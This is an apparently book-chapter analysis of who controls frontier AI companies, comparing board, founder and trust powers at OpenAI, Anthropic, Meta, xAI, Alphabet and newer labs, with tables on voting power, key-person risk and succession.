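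This explains OpenAI's defeat better than Fried and Reiter's theory does, because it identifies who had the power to reverse the board's decision. Their theory better explains why the directors started a fight they were likely to lose. The directors had no investors to answer to and no shares of their own at risk, so they had less reason to find out beforehand how the staff and Microsoft would react. The chapter similarly speculates that the directors were too far removed from the staff to sense their mood.

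The drift thesis fits the other two cases less well. At Ben & Jerry's, an ordinary corporate owner won, and staff played no decisive part. DeepMind did drift towards its parent's commercial aims, but Google owned it outright from 2014, so the drift didn't require a superstakeholder's special power.

The chapter also assumes that employees with shares act mainly for profit. The November 2023 letter does not show whether they do, because they might have signed it for money, out of loyalty to Altman, or to stop the company from collapsing. Hundreds of staff at OpenAI and Anthropic signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, although a slowdown could cost them money. Staff who own shares may therefore support a guardian in some disputes, especially if the guardian explains what is at stake.

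### Who decided each case

| Case | Formal power | Who prevailed | What they could withhold or offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The board could dismiss the chief executive | Staff, with Microsoft's help | The staff's labour; jobs and computing at Microsoft |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2021–2025 | The board could block uses of the brand | Unilever, then Magnum | Sales rights, money and seats on the board |
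| DeepMind, 2015–2021 | The founders had no right to separate | Google | Consent to a separation, money and computing |

Events at OpenAI suggest that investors' pressure was not enough by itself. Microsoft and Thrive Capital lobbied the board all weekend, but the board still appointed Shear on Sunday. It gave in two days after the staff letter. The letter was effective because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who signed it. Without that offer, 700 people would have had to find new jobs separately, and few could have kept doing the same work together. The staff therefore decided the outcome, but their threat depended on Microsoft, which did not have to cut off OpenAI's computing.

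Unilever prevailed at Ben & Jerry's because it owned the company, though its own investors pushed it to act. The activist investor Nelson Peltz advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, in late 2021 to end the boycott, and Unilever had agreed to give Peltz a board seat by the time it settled with Avi Zinger, the Israeli licensee. Ben & Jerry's independent directors could announce a decision, but they could not stop Unilever from transferring the rights they were supposed to protect.

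DeepMind's researchers could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff later did. The company's founders had begun planning how to fund a new company, but there is no sign that they had a partner who could immediately give hundreds of researchers jobs and computers. Google could therefore refuse their terms without much fear of losing the laboratory.

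## Founder control and dependence on a few people

Unilever and Google won their disputes largely because they owned the companies involved. Founders of several leading AI companies have a similar advantage even though they own much less than half of the business, because their shares carry extra votes. This gives them founder control, the power to decide shareholder votes whatever their share of the equity. Directors who block such a founder's model may lose their seats at the next annual meeting.

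Founder control also creates key-person risk, the danger that an arrangement fails because one or a few people leave, are captured or misuse their position. A company whose safety depends on one committee chair has the same risk.

### Loss, capture and misuse

The simplest failure is that a key person dies, falls ill or leaves. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. About a year later Gross, the chief executive, left for Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company, and Sutskever took over. Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati started in early 2025, lost one co-founder to Meta that October and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. Both companies carried on, but these few departures changed who made their technical decisions.

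Capture means that the key person stays in the job but serves someone else because of threats, inducements or government pressure. In early 2026 the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift some of its limits on military use of Claude. A federal court ruled on 27 August that the declaration was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic held out for months until the ruling, but a company that depended more on government contracts might have given in before a court could help.

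Suppliers can apply pressure too, and the founders' shareholder votes, however many they held, would not protect them if a supplier withheld chips. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Suppliers' contracts also govern when the company can draw some of its financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not mean suppliers have used them to pressure Anthropic.

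Misuse can happen without outside pressure. A chief executive might hide bad test results to launch ahead of a rival, or tell engineers to build a secret loyalty into a model.

These failures call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can worsen another.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a successor in advance | Loss | Misuse, if the founder picks someone who will never object |
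| Giving founders votes that investors cannot take away | Capture by investors | Misuse, because nobody can remove the founders |
| Letting the board dismiss the chief executive quickly | Misuse | Capture, because an outsider can press the directors instead |
| Keeping decision-makers' names secret | Capture | Misuse, because nobody outside knows whom to hold responsible |
| Requiring several people to agree | Capture and misuse | Loss, if too few of them are available in an emergency |

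Suppose a government demands an unfinished model and the chief executive refuses. If the board has nine members and can dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, the government can get its way by persuading five directors. If nobody can dismiss the chief executive, persuading directors does not help the government, but the board also cannot protect the public by removing a chief executive who gives in.

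### Who could overrule the person in charge

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chair and controlling shareholder. His special shares carry ten votes each. According to Meta's 2025 proxy statement to shareholders, he held about 61% of the votes while owning less than 14% of the equity. He could therefore have defeated a proposal even if every other shareholder had supported it. Issuing ordinary shares reduces his share of the votes, but Meta would have to increase their number by more than half to bring him down to 50%.

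Elon Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. In a 2016 filing with the Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX reported that Musk held 54% of the equity and 78% of the votes. Those figures are too old to describe the merged company, but its recent sale of shares to the public "concentrated power with Musk", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). xAI was once a Nevada benefit corporation, with a legal duty to consider the public benefit as well as profit, but it had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported.

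Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who stepped down as Alphabet executives in 2019, together had slightly more than half of the company's votes in early 2025, but neither had a majority alone. If they agreed, they could replace the directors, and the new board could dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai is therefore easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk, though the decision could still depend on two people.

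The two younger laboratories are private and do not have to publish their voting arrangements. The Information reported in 2025 that Murati's vote on Thinking Machines' board was worth one more than all the other directors' votes combined. Delaware law allows this if the company's charter provides for it. Nothing comparable is public about Safe Superintelligence.

| Company | Top decision-maker | Known voting power | Who could overrule that person |
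|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% (2025) | The board, until he replaced it |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 78% (2016, before the merger and listing) | The board, until he replaced it |
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai | Page and Brin together, just over 50% (2025) | The board, which Page and Brin can jointly replace |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Not public | Not public |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | Reportedly a majority of the board's votes | Nobody on the board, if the report is right |

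Companies' safety policies do little to change this. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) gives the final review to a "leadership team", which can approve a release, ask for more testing or require stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is slightly stricter. A model that has reached a critical capability level can go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" accepts the case for its safety. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, but it does not name anyone who must approve a release.

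All of these people and bodies are inside their own companies, and none has a power like that of OpenAI's safety committee. The companies can also revise their policies, so the 2025 versions may no longer describe who signs.

Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines appears to have published a policy of this kind. California's SB 53 requires one only from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A laboratory that sells little can therefore train a highly capable model without telling the public who would decide what to do with it. This matters especially for Safe Superintelligence, which said at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. If it keeps to that plan, it will make its most important decisions, about training and internal use, long before it releases anything.

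### Anthropic's Class F share

Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic before the share sale, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Even with ten votes per share, a stake that small would not have given him control. Anthropic instead created a single Class F share with no claim on profits and gave it to a limited liability company called the Founder LLC.

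The cover page of Anthropic's S-1 puts the share at "50.1% of the total voting power of our outstanding shares of capital stock". This applies to matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Unlike Zuckerberg's share of the vote, the percentage is fixed. Popular AI explains that the company therefore cannot dilute it by selling more Class A shares.

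The seven members of the Founder LLC are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since its founding, is not a member. Dina (2026) notes in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the company had called Mann a co-founder less than two weeks before it filed. The prospectus uses a narrower legal definition of "founder", which determines who votes.

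A majority of the members decides how to vote the share, so any four of the seven can direct it (Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*). The other three cannot cast their portion separately. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and the company has about 17 billion shares in total. Four founders who together own less than 6% of the equity can therefore win any general vote.

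If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, suppose three of seven founders vote for a merger, three vote against it and one abstains. If 70% of Class A votes favour the merger, the Class F share also splits 70 to 30, and the merger wins 70% of the total, as it would without the Class F share.

According to Ya Libnan, founders lose their membership in the Founder LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause". A founder whom the board dismissed as an executive without cause might therefore keep a vote in the LLC. If that founder had been chief executive, they would still help choose three directors after being replaced.

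The share is easier to capture when there are fewer members. The table shows the chance that an outsider controls enough members to direct the share, assuming each member independently has a 10% chance of coming under the outsider's control.

| Members | Votes needed | Chance that an outsider directs the share | Can they split evenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0.27% | No |
| 6 | 4 | 0.13% | Yes |
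| 5 | 3 | 0.86% | No |
| 4 | 3 | 0.37% | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | No |

With three members, capturing two is enough for a majority, and capture of the group is about ten times as likely as with seven. It is still less likely than with a single founder, who would be captured 10% of the time. An even number of members is safer than the next odd number because a majority is a larger share of the group, but half the members can then block agreement and leave the decision to Class A holders.

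The real chances are probably higher, because the founders are not independent of one another. They are longstanding colleagues with most of their wealth in the same company, and two of them, the Amodeis, are siblings. If the Amodeis always voted together, they would need only two of the other five founders.

### When the founders' share ends

Accounts differ on how the share expires. Lichtenberg reports that it disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days. Ya Libnan, describing a copy of the filing from September, reports that the share begins to expire when two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain.

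Successors could affect both whether the share continues and who controls the Founder LLC. According to Dina, the October filing lets the founders name and rank successors confidentially. The S-1's cover page also describes the founders as "initially" the only members. Suppose that by 2040 successors have replaced five of the Founder LLC's seven founders. On Lichtenberg's description, the share expires after 90 days. If successors count, it continues, and they can outvote the remaining founders five to two.

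The succession list makes it more likely that the share will outlast the founders, since they would have less reason to rank their replacements if it expired with them. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic "indefinitely" through the share, but also expects the trust to take over once enough of them leave. Both expectations can be right only if the founders eventually leave without enough successors.

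According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, if the share expires, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Shareholders would then elect about a third of the directors each year, so a hostile buyer would normally need two annual meetings to replace a majority. The buyer would also have to deal with the trust, which would keep its right to elect four of the seven directors. This arrangement protects the company from a takeover but also makes a bad board slower to replace.

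### What the share can do to a model

Shareholders do not vote on training or releases, so the Class F share does not directly affect those decisions. Because the trust chooses most of the board, Dario Amodei is easier to overrule than Zuckerberg, as long as the directors it chooses are willing to act.

The founders' voting share matters more in a long dispute. With it, they can keep three sympathetic directors on the board, defeat any shareholder proposal and, on Mowshowitz's reading, overrule the trust if employees vote with them. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei over a dangerous model, the founders could immediately seek employees' votes to try to overrule the trust.

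The founders can also try to influence who becomes a trustee. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the board's nominating committee, which Anthropic can allow because Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some independence rules. This committee must be notified before the trustees appoint a new trustee, so a founder can learn the name early and try to change the trustees' minds.

### The case for founder control

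Founders are freer than an ordinary board to disappoint investors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted by Ya Libnan, that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt its financial interests even in the long term. It says it has already chosen not to build image and video generators, for example, so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. An ordinary board might have made the same choice, but an activist investor could then have campaigned to replace the board.

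Founder control also allows fast decisions. A founder who learns on a Friday evening that a model's tests stopped early can cancel Monday's launch without worrying about a shareholder revolt, while a committee might not have met by then. Speed is most valuable for shutting down a model, where an hour's delay may matter, but the founder can launch a model just as quickly.

Founder control also makes responsibility clearer. If Meta releases a dangerous model, everyone knows that Mark Zuckerberg could have prevented it, whereas OpenAI named nobody in its announcements about GPT-6 Astra. This makes a founder more careful only if blame has consequences, which may have to come from courts, regulators, customers or staff.

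The Class F share protects Anthropic's founders from other people's financial pressure, but the founders also have their own money at stake. At the $83 offer price, each founder's ordinary shares were worth about $20 billion, so a decision that cut the share price by 10% would have cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, which reduces their personal interest in the price, but the charities they support would also receive more if the price rose.

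### The case against it

The main objection is that nobody may be able to correct a founder who is wrong. Meta's shareholders spent years raising concerns about children's safety at annual meetings, and the company pushed back. Ya Libnan reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. A board that other shareholders could replace would have had more reason to listen, since the people complaining could have voted it out. No one can know whether it would have acted sooner, and companies without a controlling founder also ignore warnings.

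xAI had a similar experience with a model. In January 2026 its Grok chatbot was producing sexualised images of real people at users' request. xAI tightened the restrictions after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and British and Californian authorities opened investigations. There is no public sign that xAI's own board or investors forced the change. Governments could act because the images were public. They would have found it much harder to correct a bad decision about a model that xAI used only internally.

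Succession is another weakness. Founders who have good judgement about AI today may lose it within ten years, and their successors may never have had it. Investors who buy shares because they trust Dario Amodei have no assurance about the people on a confidential list. Anthropic's prospectus describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That claim rests on their history and expertise, which they cannot transfer with their votes.

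### How dual-class companies perform and age

Companies with more than one class of voting shares have become common. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of companies going public in the United States in 2025 had several classes, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did.

Ritter compared technology companies that have listed since 1980 with similar stocks. In the three years after listing, companies with several share classes returned about 19 percentage points more than the similar stocks, while those with one class returned 2.4 points less. Founder control may not have caused the higher returns. Founders with the most promising businesses can demand the most votes, so investors may have accepted several share classes in companies that would have done well anyway.

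The advantage seems to fade as companies age. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies started out with higher valuations than similar single-class companies but lost this premium within about six to nine years. Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in a speech that year that seven or more years after listing, companies whose dual-class shares had no expiry rule traded at a significant discount to those whose shares had one.

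One explanation is that founders gradually sell their shares but keep their votes, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes. At Anthropic, by Lichtenberg's account, a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted. Four founders who did so would direct a majority of the general vote while owning about 0.1% of the company.

These studies measure shareholder returns, which are a poor guide to safety. A founder who withheld a lucrative but dangerous model would reduce returns and might be doing what the company's mission required. The evidence on ageing is more useful because it suggests that investors become less confident in a founder's judgement after several years. AI changes faster than most industries, so a founder who understood the main risks of 2026 could be out of date well before the seventh year.

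### Expiry dates and succession plans

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds and other shareholders, recommends that extra votes expire within seven years of a company's listing unless shareholders extend them. If Anthropic had followed this rule, the founders' majority would have ended in November 2033. A fixed date prevents permanent control without anyone having to prove that a founder has become unfit.

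However, the date might come at a bad time. If Anthropic had an extremely dangerous model in late 2033, the founders would lose control just as investors had the most to gain from releasing it. A rule that ends a founder's control only when the founder leaves avoids this problem, but it doesn't help if a founder stays too long. It also needs the founder's consent. In 2016 Facebook, now Meta, planned to convert Zuckerberg's special shares into ordinary ones if he resigned or the company dismissed him for cause. The rule was part of a plan to issue non-voting shares, which Facebook abandoned in 2017 after shareholders sued.

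Succession plans mainly help when a key person is lost. Anthropic's ranked list should let the Founder LLC fill a vacancy without an argument, and keeping the list secret makes it harder for outsiders to threaten or court a successor. But secrecy also prevents shareholders from judging the candidates, and a founder who wanted to protect a bad decision could choose someone certain to defend it. The founders could reduce this danger by letting the trustees review the list in confidence and object to weak candidates.

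If Dario Amodei became seriously ill, his successor in the Founder LLC would gain one vote of seven, but the board would choose the next chief executive. Until it did, someone would have to decide what to do about any dangerous model. A good plan would name an acting decision-maker and forbid new releases until the board had met.

### Disclosure and protected channels for staff

Listed companies must tell investors about serious risks, including dependence on particular people. Anthropic warns that its founders' power means Class A shareholders generally cannot change the result of a vote, "regardless of how they vote". Investors who dislike this can refuse to buy the shares or ask for a lower price. People who might be harmed by a model get the same information but don't have these options. Regulators and journalists can still use the disclosure to find out whom to question.

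Staff can provide information that founders would prefer to hide. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating when employees who assess or manage critical safety risks report a serious danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share the report with that person.

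The protection covers only some of the people who might know about a problem. An engineer who works on ordinary products and sees a falsified test may not qualify. A quarterly summary could also arrive weeks after a launch. At a company such as Meta, the directors who read it would owe their seats to the founder, who might be the subject of the report. The channel would work better if urgent reports also went directly to a body outside the founder's control, such as OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust.

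Fan and Nguyen propose a stronger remedy, which is to amend corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. The requirement would cover companies like Thinking Machines, which might never create such a committee voluntarily. But a founder who controls the company could comply by filling the committee with friends, so the law would also need to specify who could appoint and remove its members.

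### Guardians can be key people too

Passing the founders' powers to a trust avoids a sudden transfer to investors, and Mowshowitz expects roughly this at Anthropic. The company has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its special share. KSL reports that if someone not committed to the mission obtained the share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions leave directors a lot of freedom, so the outcome would depend heavily on who the directors were.

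The trust itself depends on very few people. It has five seats, and three votes are always enough to appoint a trustee. An outsider who controlled three trustees could appoint more allies as trustees and, if the trustees also choose directors by majority vote, decide who fills most of the board. By comparison, it takes four founders to direct the Class F share. The trustees' lack of a financial interest in Anthropic does not protect them from threats or government pressure.

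Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but KSL lists only two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. If one is ill, only one member remains, and if they disagree, there is no majority. Both have long experience of running large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher. A third member with technical expertise would reduce both problems.

OpenAI has become somewhat less dependent on Zico Kolter, the chair of its safety committee, because Paul Christiano now appears eligible to replace him. If both left, the nonprofit might again have to look for someone new. The prospect of profit could also subtly sway the other directors. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

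Some of the most important people in these decisions have no vote. A committee can stop a launch after faulty tests only if someone notices the faults. If only one engineer understands the testing software and that engineer resigns, the committee may receive a confident but mistaken report. A founder who wanted that result could move the engineer to another team instead of defying the committee.

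Companies can guard against this fairly easily. Two people should be able to run every important test, and outside evaluators should keep their own copies of the methods and results. The safety committee or trust should hear directly from the testers and learn at once if one leaves or changes jobs. The harder problem is that few people have the necessary skills, and the laboratories keep hiring them from one another.
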